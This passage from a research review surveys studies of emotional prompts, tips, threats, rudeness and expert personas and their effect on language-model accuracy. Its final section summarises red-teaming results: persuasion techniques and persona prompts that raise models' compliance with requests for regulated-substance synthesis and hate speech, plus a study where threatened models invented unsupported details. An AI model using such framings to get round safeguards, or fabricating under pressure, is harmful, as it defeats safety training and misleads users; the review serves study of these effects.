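*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, a method that adds emotional sentences to ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues wrote 11 of these sentences, inspired by psychological theories of motivation and self-control. The best known is "This is very important to my career." Others express doubt ("Are you sure?") or encouragement ("Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence"). They tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, and reported relative gains of 8 percent on Instruction Induction, a set of 24 simple language tasks, and 115 percent on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

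A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so even a small improvement can be a large relative gain when the starting score is very low. The table shows averages over the six models. On BIG-Bench, random guessing scores 0 and human experts score 100.

| Tasks and starting prompts | No added sentence | Average of the 11 | Best of the 11 | Relative gain from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
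| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7% |
| Instruction Induction, by APE | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7% |
| The same with five examples, human-written | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9% |
| The same with five examples, by APE | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8% |
| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17% |
| BIG-Bench, by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 213% |

The 115 percent matches the average of the last two rows, and the 8 percent matches the average of the other four. The 213 percent is so high mostly because of how the scores are scaled. If every BIG-Bench task had four options and experts got everything right, a score of 2.39 would mean 26.8 percent correct and 7.47 would mean 30.6 percent, a relative gain of 14 percent.

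Both headline figures also use the best of the 11 sentences, chosen after scoring. Someone who chose a sentence beforehand could expect only the average gain, which was less than half a point for human-written prompts on BIG-Bench. For GPT-4, the strongest model tested, the sentences on average lowered the Instruction Induction score from 80.75 to 78.96 when the prompt contained no examples, and raised it from 82.13 to 84.12 when the prompt contained examples.

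The only large gain came with prompts that performed poorly. GPT-4 scored 6.70 on BIG-Bench with APE's prompts, and adding an emotional sentence raised its score to 14.67 on average. That was still below the 22.69 it scored with the human-written prompts and no added sentence.

Some of the 11 sentences aren't emotional. One is a request for a confidence score between 0 and 1. The most effective sentence on BIG-Bench combined that request with a plea about the user's career and an instruction to explain the main reasons for the answer. That instruction is procedural, and it may explain why the sentence was effective.

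Li and colleagues also reported that the sentences made answers to TruthfulQA 19 percent more truthful and 12 percent more informative. These figures match the average gains, in percentage points, when each model's best sentence is chosen separately for each measure, which gave two different sentences. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, gave only true answers with its best sentence for truthfulness, but none of them was informative.

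In another test, 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions and scored the ones written with EmotionPrompt 10.9 percent higher on average. They compared only one pair of answers per question, so some of the difference could come from ordinary variation between replies.

### Tips from one dollar to a thousand

In late 2023 a social media post claimed that models write better answers when the user offers a tip. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested this on 11 tasks, such as judging grammar and spotting sarcasm, with three sizes of Llama 2 and the then-current version of ChatGPT. They ended the prompt with "I'm going to tip $1 for a perfect response!", the same offer with a larger amount, or a statement that there would be no tip. Each model made 11,000 predictions per version of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

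| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| No tip | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 tip | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 tip | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $100 tip | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |
| Question rephrased as a command | 49.4 | 54.4 | 64.3 | 78.3 |

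The smallest model gained about 10 points from a small tip, the largest Llama model lost up to 8 points, and ChatGPT barely changed. Every model did worse with $1,000 than with $1, though a paid worker would be expected to do better for more money. Rephrasing the question as a command also raised the smallest model's score by 7.6 points. Much of its gain from the tip may therefore have had nothing to do with money.

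Salinas and Morstatter also found that adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's predictions. ChatGPT's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, because the new mistakes and the new correct answers nearly cancelled out.

### The Wharton study

In May 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on the *All-In* podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", for instance with physical violence (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Researchers Test If Sergey Brin's Threat Prompts Improve AI Accuracy*). He added that people rarely discuss this because they feel weird about it. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published that August, tested his claim.

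They compared a plain prompt with eight framings:

- a tip of a thousand dollars
- a tip of a trillion dollars
- a threat to punch the model
- a threat to kick a puppy
- a threat to report the model to HR
- EmotionPrompt's line about the user's career
- an email warning that the model will be shut down and replaced unless it answers correctly in all of 100 trials
- a story about a mother's cancer treatment

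The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They answered 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65 percent, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten answer choices. Every model answered every question 25 times under each of the nine conditions.

Threats and tips made no meaningful difference overall. Meincke and colleagues compared eight framings with the plain prompt on five models, which gave 40 comparisons per benchmark. They found five statistically significant differences on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about two per benchmark at the usual 5 percent threshold, so some of the effects are probably real. But those on GPQA were small, such as a 4-point difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the career line. On MMLU-Pro, the shutdown email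 sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores because they often responded to the email and left the question unanswered. The only notable improvement was nearly 10 points on MMLU-Pro for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the cancer story.

Scores moved much more on individual questions. Adding a framing raised accuracy on a GPQA question by up to 36 points and lowered it by up to 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest drop was 35. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which framing.

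Chance alone could produce swings this large. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference in its accuracy between two sets of 25 tries has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Among 198 such questions, one or two would rise by 36 points or more by chance in a single comparison, and the study made 40 comparisons on that benchmark. Results vary less on questions that are much easier or harder, so some of the swings may be real, but the most extreme ones are weak evidence of a real effect.

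### Why an optimizer can still pick a threat

Even real swings that cancel out can mislead an optimizer with few training questions. Suppose a threat raises a model's chance of success by 20 points on a quarter of all questions, lowers it by 20 points on another quarter, and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is zero. But 16 randomly chosen questions will seldom contain equal numbers that gain and lose. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the effect from one question to the next, the average effect on $n$ questions has a standard deviation of

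$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\tfrac14 (0.2)^2 + \tfrac14 (0.2)^2} \approx 0.14$$

That is 3.5 points with 16 questions, 2 points with 50, and 1 point with 200. If an optimizer tried eight such framings, each helping and hurting different questions, the best one would raise the score on 16 questions by about 5 points on average. The gain would disappear on new questions.

This is in addition to the luck that helped the starship prompt. Running each question 25 times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the threat would still suit those 16 questions.

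### The Windsurf prompt

The story about the mother's cancer treatment came from Windsurf, a commercial code editor with a built-in AI assistant, made by a company then called Codeium. Willison's *Leaked Windsurf prompt* (2025) describes finding the text by searching the installed program's files for the word "cancer". The prompt tells the model it is an expert coder who "desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment". In the story, Codeium has kindly let the coder "pretend to be an AI" after the previous one "was killed for not validating their work themselves". The reward for finishing a task without unnecessary changes is a billion dollars.

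Andy Zhang, an engineer at Windsurf, replied that the text was "purely for r&d" and that the company didn't use it in its coding assistant or anything else in production. Willison had assumed that recent models no longer needed prompts like this, and wondered whether Codeium had test results showing otherwise.

The prompt combines a persona, a death threat, a bribe and a sick relative. Nothing suggests that an optimizer wrote it, so people apparently write prompts this melodramatic by hand too.

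Meincke and colleagues changed the expert coder to an expert at academic questions, replaced Codeium with Wharton, and otherwise left the text nearly intact. The 10-point gain for Gemini 2.0 Flash doesn't show that pity or fear helped, because the story also contains a broad hint that the model should check its work, which is an ordinary instruction. A test that kept the hint but removed the part about the mother would show which mattered. Meincke and colleagues regard the gain as a quirk of one model.

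A quirk can still be useful to an optimizer, which usually works with a single task model. If the cancer story really gives Gemini 2.0 Flash 10 more points on new engineering questions, an optimizer for that model and task should keep it, regardless of its effect on GPT-4o. Studies that average over many models show that threats are bad general advice, but a search could still find a threat that works for one model on one task.

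### Insults and death threats

The best-known evidence that rudeness helps is a small study, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). They wrote five versions of each of 50 multiple-choice questions, from very polite to very rude, and gave them to GPT-4o. One rude opening was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8 percent to 84.8 percent.

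On 50 questions, a difference of four percentage points amounts to two questions. Dobariya and Kumar ran each version ten times and based their significance tests on the ten runs. Such a test can show that the difference recurs on those 50 questions, but not that it would appear on others. An optimizer has the same problem when it selects a prompt that scores well on its own set of questions but not on new ones.

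The pattern didn't hold up even on the original questions when *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) retested GPT-4o on them in February 2026. The model scored 82.6 percent with very rude wording and 82.2 percent with very polite wording, both higher than the 80.4 percent it scored with neutral wording.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested similar openings on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions on six subjects and comparing the results question by question. Rudeness generally lowered accuracy slightly, but the drop was statistically significant only for the GPT and Llama models in some humanities subjects. When they pooled the subjects, it was mostly no longer significant.

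The 2026 study by Dobariya and Kumar also included 570 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the five tones. One of the threats was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Neutral | Very rude | Threat | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
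| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |

Threats lowered the scores of three models and raised the score of one. The large losses are better established than the gain. GPT-5-nano lost 11 points, or about 63 questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 1.3 points, or seven or eight questions. The significance test for that gain again used only the ten runs. For Flash Lite, whose answers hardly varied between runs, Dobariya and Kumar compared individual questions and found the 6.7-point loss clearly significant.

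They suggest that tone affects how much a model reasons before it answers, and that a threat may make GPT-5-nano spend effort checking for policy violations. They call this explanation speculative. A simpler possibility is that some replies addressed the threat and never gave an answer letter, as happened with the Wharton email.

### A threat study that didn't check the answers

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) reports gains of up to 1,336 percent from threats. The study collected 3,390 responses from versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on ten kinds of task, including policy analysis, programming and translation. Its 11 measures include the number of characters, words and sentences, the variety of the vocabulary, and how often words from certain lists appear, but none of them measures whether the answer was correct.

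The 1,336 percent increase was in formal language in Claude's policy evaluations. Going from one formal expression per page to about 14 would be an increase of roughly that size, whether or not the policy advice improved. The "threat" in this case came from a category whose example, "you are the expert", isn't threatening. The same responses were 173 percent longer and scored 78 percent lower on expressions of certainty. Few programmers would want one of the largest gains in programming, a response to a Python sorting task that was 1,302 percent longer.

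Even by these measures, improvements were rare. Samancioglu counts 176 responses with significant gains, or 5.2 percent of the total, and finds significant negative effects in about a third of the conditions. An optimizer that scored prompts this way would likely keep threats because its score would reward long and formal answers. Because of this flaw in the score, keeping them would not be evidence that threats improve the work.

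### Promised pay and newer models

The broadest recent test of incentives is *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), in which economists examined whether chatbots could complete paid online experiments in place of people. They gave 23 models eight tasks from such experiments, including adding numbers, solving small Sudokus and counting the zeros in a grid. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the best available in early 2026. One prompt promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and another ruled out any payment.

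The models got 68.6 percent right with the bonus and 68.1 percent without it. Each figure is based on 3,680 answers, so an average effect of much more than 2 points would probably have been visible. The bonus couldn't help with addition, because the models already solved every problem, but they solved only a quarter of the Sudokus, which left plenty of room for improvement. The bonus raised scores for some combinations of model and task and lowered them for others, without a clear pattern.

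Models that reason before answering can write more or less reasoning, so Belotti and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model can't try harder because it runs the same fixed computation regardless of what is promised in the prompt. Dobariya and Kumar found in early tests that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40 percent with the tone of the prompt. Belotti and colleagues also capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, so a model that responded to the bonus by thinking longer might have reached the limit before finishing its answer.

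*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that encouraging prompts raise the level of motivation that models report, and that models perform better on tasks for which they report more motivation. These two findings alone don't show that encouragement improves performance, because models might simply report more motivation for tasks that are easy for them. In that case, encouragement would raise the reported motivation without improving the answers.

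Pressure can also change which answers a model gives. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) found that threatening GPT-5.6 Luna with removal for low accuracy made it fill in more details that a text didn't contain, a change in honesty more than in skill.

### When the user is upset

Emotional appeals have fared much like tips in recent tests. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, took questions from six benchmarks and put a sentence before each one expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" for fear. Accuracy usually barely changed. It changed more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently. Stronger wording made little difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by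 GPT-4o.

Rewriting the question itself lowered accuracy more than adding a sentence did. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, adding a sentence at the start changed the accuracy of four models by less than 2 points, but rewriting the problem in a tone of surprise lowered each model's accuracy by about 7 or 8 points. *TEMPER* (2026) also reports that emotional versions of math and science problems lowered the accuracy of 18 models by 2 to 10 points. Accuracy partly recovered when a program that had never seen the originals rewrote the emotional versions in neutral language, which suggests that the style caused part of the drop. A system prompt leaves the user's question unchanged, so the small effects of an added sentence better indicate what an optimizer could gain.

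Zhao and colleagues did get modest gains from emotion. They ran each training question with each of the six emotions and recorded which versions the model answered correctly. They then trained a small neural network, EmotionRL, to choose an emotion for a new question based on a numerical summary of the question's meaning. In training, an emotion that led to a right answer counted about 2.7 times as much as one that led to a wrong answer. Across five benchmarks, EmotionRL matched or beat the average result of using one emotion throughout. A comparison with six unemotional sentences would show whether the gains came from emotion or only from choosing among six wordings.

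An ordinary prompt optimizer can't use this, because it produces a single prompt for all questions. A developer would need a separate program to choose the wording for each question before it reaches the task model.

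## Experiments on assigned roles and expert personas

Guides to writing prompts often recommend giving the model a role that suits the task, such as a lawyer for a legal question. Roles seem more likely to help than threats because text by mathematicians, for example, probably contains better mathematics than the average web page, and the word "mathematician" might steer a model toward that kind of text. A role might also get the model to explain its reasoning. The SPRIG search kept few roles, but direct comparisons of the same questions with and without a role have shown effects ranging from large gains to losses.

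### Two early successes

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested role prompts on the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. The user's first message assigned the model a role, such as an excellent math teacher, and the model wrote several replies accepting it. The researchers chose the most convincing reply and placed both messages before every question. Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 reasoning benchmarks and hardly changed on the other two.

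The largest gain was on a task of joining the last letters of several words, where accuracy rose from 23.8 to 84.2 percent. Kong and colleagues concluded that a role can trigger step-by-step reasoning without an explicit instruction to reason that way, and their results fit this well. The role added an average of 41 points on the three tasks where the model normally answered with little or no reasoning, and 3 points on the nine where it already reasoned. "Let's think step by step" also helped greatly on those three tasks, and beat the role on two of them.

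One of the bigger gains on the other nine tasks was on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer choices. It doesn't look like a gain from expertise:

| Role given to ChatGPT | AQuA (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5 |
| Math teacher | 63.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 |
| Police officer or farmer | 59.8 |
| Writer | 55.5 |
| Careless student | 51.6 |
| Beginner at math | 45.3 |

The model did about as well in the role of a police officer as in the role of a mathematician, though police officers have no special knowledge of algebra. The teacher prompt also contains more than a role, because it includes a reply in which the model accepts the role and promises to explain concepts correctly and clearly. With only a plain request to be a math teacher, the model scored 57.1 percent, nine more correct answers out of 254 than with no role.

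In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 invent a different expert for each request and then answer as that expert. When GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, it preferred the expert's answer 48.5 percent of the time and the ordinary one 23 percent.

The invented biographies are long, and some contain an outline of the answer. For example, the description of the physicist who explains the structure of an atom already mentions protons, neutrons, electron shells and nuclear forces. By the deletion test, that description is partly information about the task. The expert answers were also 28 percent longer, and model judges can rate longer answers higher. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the method on reasoning benchmarks and found an average accuracy gain of 1 percent, which was not statistically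 significant.

### No average gain on factual questions

The largest test of roles on factual questions is *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023). It covers 162 roles and nine open models from four families, using 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The roles were 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. Some prompts assigned the role to the model, and others to the person talking to it.

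None of the roles significantly improved accuracy over a prompt without a role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over a mismatched role.

For many questions, at least one role led to the right answer, and choosing the best role for each question afterwards raised the total score considerably. This isn't evidence that the roles contain useful expertise, because a model that guessed at random among four options under 162 different prompts would almost certainly be right at least once.

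Zheng and colleagues then tried to predict the best role in advance. One method used the role most similar to the question, another identified the question's subject and used the role that had worked best for that subject, and a third was trained to predict good roles directly. Most of these methods were only slightly better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen2.5-72B they were worse.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. A 2025 report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, from the Wharton group that tested threats and tips, is subtitled "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy". Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, cite it among several evaluations in which the effects of roles on accuracy were small, uneven and hard to predict. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, found that role-play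 prompts made Llama 3 worse on 7 of 12 reasoning datasets.

Roles do have some effect, though. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". For all seven models and all five datasets, results varied more between personas than between rewordings. A search over many roles can therefore find real differences as well as accidental ones.

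### The best role afterwards and the best guess beforehand

A study that chooses the role after seeing the scores can report a gain from roles even when a typical role hurts performance. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and reported gains of up to 44 points. Their main results show only the best role and position for each model and task, but they also published full scores for some models. They tested GPT-4.1-mini with eight roles in three positions (before the question, after it, or split around it), 24 prompts in all. The table shows the model's results on AQuA's 254 questions.

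| Prompt | Correct answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 211 | 83.1 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 216 | 85.0 |
| Best of the 24 role prompts ("literacy specialist") | 219 | 86.2 |
| Average of the 24 role prompts | 207 | 81.5 |
| "Mathematician", in its three positions | 200 to 207 | 78.7 to 81.5 |

Only five of the 24 role prompts beat using no role. The best of them led to eight more correct answers, but it assigned the role of literacy specialist, which few people would choose for algebra. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini 100 times which of the eight roles suited this benchmark, it included the mathematician every time and the literacy specialist once. A developer who chose the mathematician on that advice would have lost between four and 11 correct answers.

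Chance could explain much of the literacy specialist's lead, but perhaps not all of it, because that role scored highest in all three positions. The scoring program may also have contributed, since it looked for the first text that matched the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E. Algebra solutions often use these letters for other things, so a role could change the score by changing how the model lays out its work.

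The 44-point gain probably has a similar cause. Gemma 3 12B scored 23 percent on AQuA with "Let's think step by step" and 67 percent with its best role. Guessing would score 20 percent, and the same model solved 85 percent of the GSM8K problems with the same phrase. The program was therefore most likely misreading many of the model's AQuA answers.

Choosing the best role prompt after seeing the scores also affects the study's overall count, in which roles beat both plain prompts in about two-thirds of model-task pairs. For each of the 15 open models, Khan and colleagues tried two preselected roles in three positions and kept the best of the six scores. If roles made no difference and ties were rare, each of the eight prompts (six with roles and two plain) would be equally likely to score highest, so a role prompt would score highest about three-quarters of the time.

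A prompt optimizer selects a prompt after scoring the candidates, so a role in the winning prompt is weak evidence that roles help unless the prompt also does well on held-out questions.

### Open-ended answers change more than factual ones

Roles have clearer effects when the task is to give advice or write a document. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With the most carefully selected roles, the rating for expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and the average of the six ratings was almost unchanged. Roles helped slightly with requests for advice but made explanations worse, adding jargon and caveats where a plain answer was better.

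This helps reconcile the findings of Xu and colleagues with those of Zheng and colleagues. A judge that rewards depth will prefer an answer written in an expert persona even if the persona adds no knowledge, whereas a multiple-choice test gives no credit for depth.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found the same split within one study. A short description of an expert lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6 percent to 68.0 percent, and a long one lowered it to 66.3 percent. On MT-Bench, where a model rates open-ended answers out of ten, long descriptions raised the ratings in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, but lowered them in coding, math and humanities. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn facts in the first stage of training, on ordinary text, and learn style and format later, when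 they are trained to follow instructions. On this view, a role strengthens what the model learned in the later stage but interferes with recalling facts. This explanation fits most of their results, but it doesn't obviously predict the higher ratings for reasoning.

Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Every role raised these models' ratings in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it suited the question. The researchers infer that the roles helped because the extra text lengthened the models' reasoning, and that the expertise was irrelevant. Replacing the roles with neutral text of the same length would help test this.

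The age of the model also matters. The largest gains in Kong and colleagues' experiments came from getting a 2023 chatbot to reason on tasks where it otherwise didn't. Newer models often reason unprompted, so there is less for a role to improve.

Ji and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on newer models. They collected real conversations in which users had assigned a role, made two versions of each request differing only in the role, and added rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. The table shows the effect of the role on five of their eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

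| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | Following the added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

A language model judged the first two columns, and its ratings of depth agreed well with those of three human readers. Longer answers did not fully explain the gains in depth and completeness. It is unclear whether the role made answers more correct, because the direction of that effect depended on which model judged them.

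The losses in the last column are surprisingly large for a few added words. Compliance fell more for rules about the answer's content than for rules about its format. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, list following a format among the things that roles improve. The two studies measured different things, and a judge may reward a well-organized answer even if it breaks an exact word limit.

An optimizer could therefore keep a role in one search and drop it in another. The depth a role adds to answers may raise the score when a model rates them, but the role may lower the score when a program requires an exact format.

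### Fictional characters are a separate case

Nearly all of this evidence concerns occupations. An occupational role such as "You are a mathematician" can give a little information about the task, such as the standard and vocabulary of a good answer. A fictional character, such as the starship commander in Battle and Gollapudi's prompt, also comes with a name, a personality and often a plot, which are mostly unrelated to the question.

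Research on fictional characters mostly examines how well models play them. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) finds that models portray characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) includes the computer HAL 9000 and Gaston, the villain of "Beauty and the Beast", in a study of role-playing, instruction following and safety over long conversations. How convincingly a model plays a character is weak evidence of how well it does tasks such as arithmetic in that role.

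There is very little evidence on whether playing a character improves a model's task performance. The starship prompt did not help on new questions in a test on a single old model. Kong and colleagues had ChatGPT play a talking coin that always knows which side is up, and its accuracy at tracking coin flips rose from 55.2 to 89.4 percent. But "Let's think step by step" raised it to 98.8 percent, so the persona probably wasn't what helped.

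*Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert roles usually helped or made no difference, but that irrelevant details, such as a name or a color, often lowered performance, even in the largest models. A fictional character consists largely of such details, so there is some reason to expect that assigning one would lower performance too.

A distinctive voice can also obscure the answer. When Khan and colleagues told models to be poets, GPT-4o-mini scored 20 percent on AQuA, compared with 67 percent with no role. Gemma 2 9B fell to 4 percent, far below guessing, probably because most of its replies contained no answer the scoring program could recognize. A captain's log could cause the same problem. Testing whether the story itself matters would require comparing a plain navigator, a named navigator, and the same named navigator in an emergency, using the same questions and a scoring program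 that can find the answer in all three.

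## Whether the same framings change refusals and honesty

Threats and tips rarely raise accuracy, and roles mostly change the style of an answer, but a search can still keep such wording by luck or because its proposer tends to write it. The harm depends on how the wording affects the model's trained norms. Researchers have measured its effect on whether models refuse harmful requests, admit ignorance, and keep to rules when a target is out of reach. The same pressure can strengthen one of these norms and weaken another.

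### Nine framings and 440 unsafe requests

In one small experiment, a researcher put nine short framings in front of the same prompts and measured both performance and refusals. The experiment tested a small and a large version of three open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. To measure refusals, the researcher used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 prompts that a safe model should refuse, and had the larger gpt-oss model judge whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives the median percentage changes for seven of the nine framings, relative to the same models without any framing.

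| Framing | Python coding | TruthfulQA | Compliance, gpt-oss | Compliance, Llama | Compliance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a PhD-level expert | −1.5 | −12.0 | −30.0 | +18.5 | +40.5 |
| Threat to end the session | +2.6 | −1.6 | −34.0 | −13.1 | −36.3 |
| Guilt | +1.1 | −1.7 | −40.7 | −15.2 | −13.7 |
| Flattery | +3.6 | −2.8 | −33.4 | −13.9 | −14.9 |
| Urgency | +1.5 | −0.9 | −34.2 | −18.6 | −2.5 |
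| "Our only shot" | −1.5 | −9.3 | −32.0 | −3.7 | +0.7 |
| Take a deep breath | +1.0 | +2.4 | −27.6 | +5.7 | −9.2 |

Compliance here is the share of unsafe requests that the model carried out, so a minus sign means more refusals. Threats and guilt lowered compliance in all three families. Only the expert framing reliably raised average compliance across the six models, though it lowered compliance for gpt-oss.

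These changes are relative, so a rise of 40 percent could mean going from 5 percent of requests to 7, or from 50 to 70. A developer would care far more about the second. The expert framing also tells the model to be rigorous and precise, and some of the extra compliance may come from that instruction rather than the role.

All nine framings lowered gpt-oss's compliance with harmful requests by similar amounts, from 28 to 41 percent. Even the advice to take a deep breath had this effect, so the emotional content probably had little to do with the drop. Perhaps any unrelated sentence in front of a harmful request makes the request look like an attempt at manipulation. A neutral sentence of the same length would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

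The expert framing lowered the median score on TruthfulQA, coding and GPQA Diamond, so scores on those tasks would give an optimizer no good reason to keep it. Flattery and threats gave the largest coding gains, and both made every model family refuse more. Urgency raised the Llama models' median performance by 18 percent and lowered their compliance by 19 percent. If such gains are real, an optimizer would keep wording that strengthens refusals, which is the opposite of what the drift hypothesis predicts.

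These effects may well not be real. Each performance test ran only once. Every framing lowered the GPQA score by 1 to 7 percent, but the typical standard error was 8.6 percent on GPQA and 2.8 percent on coding. The safety test ran 16 times, but always on the same 440 requests, so its significance tests have the same weakness as those in the studies of rudeness. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are models from 2024.

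### Persuasion with matched controls

A much larger experiment from the Wharton School included the control sentences that the small one lacked. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context. They combined each prompt with a request for help making one of six regulated substances and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on. They ran each combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

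| Principle | Control (%) | Persuasive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47 | 83 |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23 | 45 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 |
| All seven | 35.3 | 51.3 |

Compliance rose for every principle in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The absolute rates are weak evidence of how often these models comply in general, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused.

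Commitment had the largest effect, but it requires a conversation in which the model first agrees to a milder request and then receives the real one. A fixed system prompt can't do that, so the other six principles are a better guide to what an optimizer could write. Their average increase is about 12 points.

The controls differ from one another by more than that, with compliance ranging from 19 to 57 percent for the same models and substances. Judging by the published examples, the control for commitment is the bare request, and the models complied with it 47 percent of the time. The controls for authority, liking and unity add a short scene or remark that isn't meant to persuade, and the models complied with those only about half as often. Even with the persuasive versions of those three, and of reciprocity, the models complied less often than with the bare request.

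So most of these framings are persuasive only compared with a similar framing that lacks the persuasive element. Adding an appeal to liking to the plain request would, on these figures, lead to more refusals. This agrees with the gpt-oss results, and it matters for prompt optimization, which usually compares a plain seed prompt with a decorated one. Social proof is one of the exceptions. Even its control makes the request sound routine, and that control had the highest rate of the seven.

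Newer models seem harder to persuade. In an earlier study by the same group, with GPT-4o mini and an easier request, persuasion raised compliance from 33 to 72 percent. Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in newer models to both the harder request and the models' reasoning, which sometimes included a remark that the user was trying to flatter.

### Personas and rudeness

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which a persona in the prompt made replies from the first version of ChatGPT significantly more toxic. It also reports that refusals in Chinese models vary with the persona, the prompt template and the social group in question.

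The most recent figures come from *PersonaHate* (2026), which describes a method for generating examples of hate speech to study by prompting a model to write as one of 100 personas about one of 34 groups. Refusals fell from 96.2 percent with direct requests to 29.5 percent with persona prompts for GPT-4o-mini, from 100 to 79.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100 to 87.7 percent for Claude 3 Haiku.

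The count of refusals relied on stock phrases such as "as an AI". A model that declines in the voice of its persona would be unlikely to use that phrase, so some responses counted as compliance may have been refusals. The prompts also paired the personas with requests for hateful text, whereas an optimizer's persona, such as a ship's purser who reads invoices, comes with no such cue.

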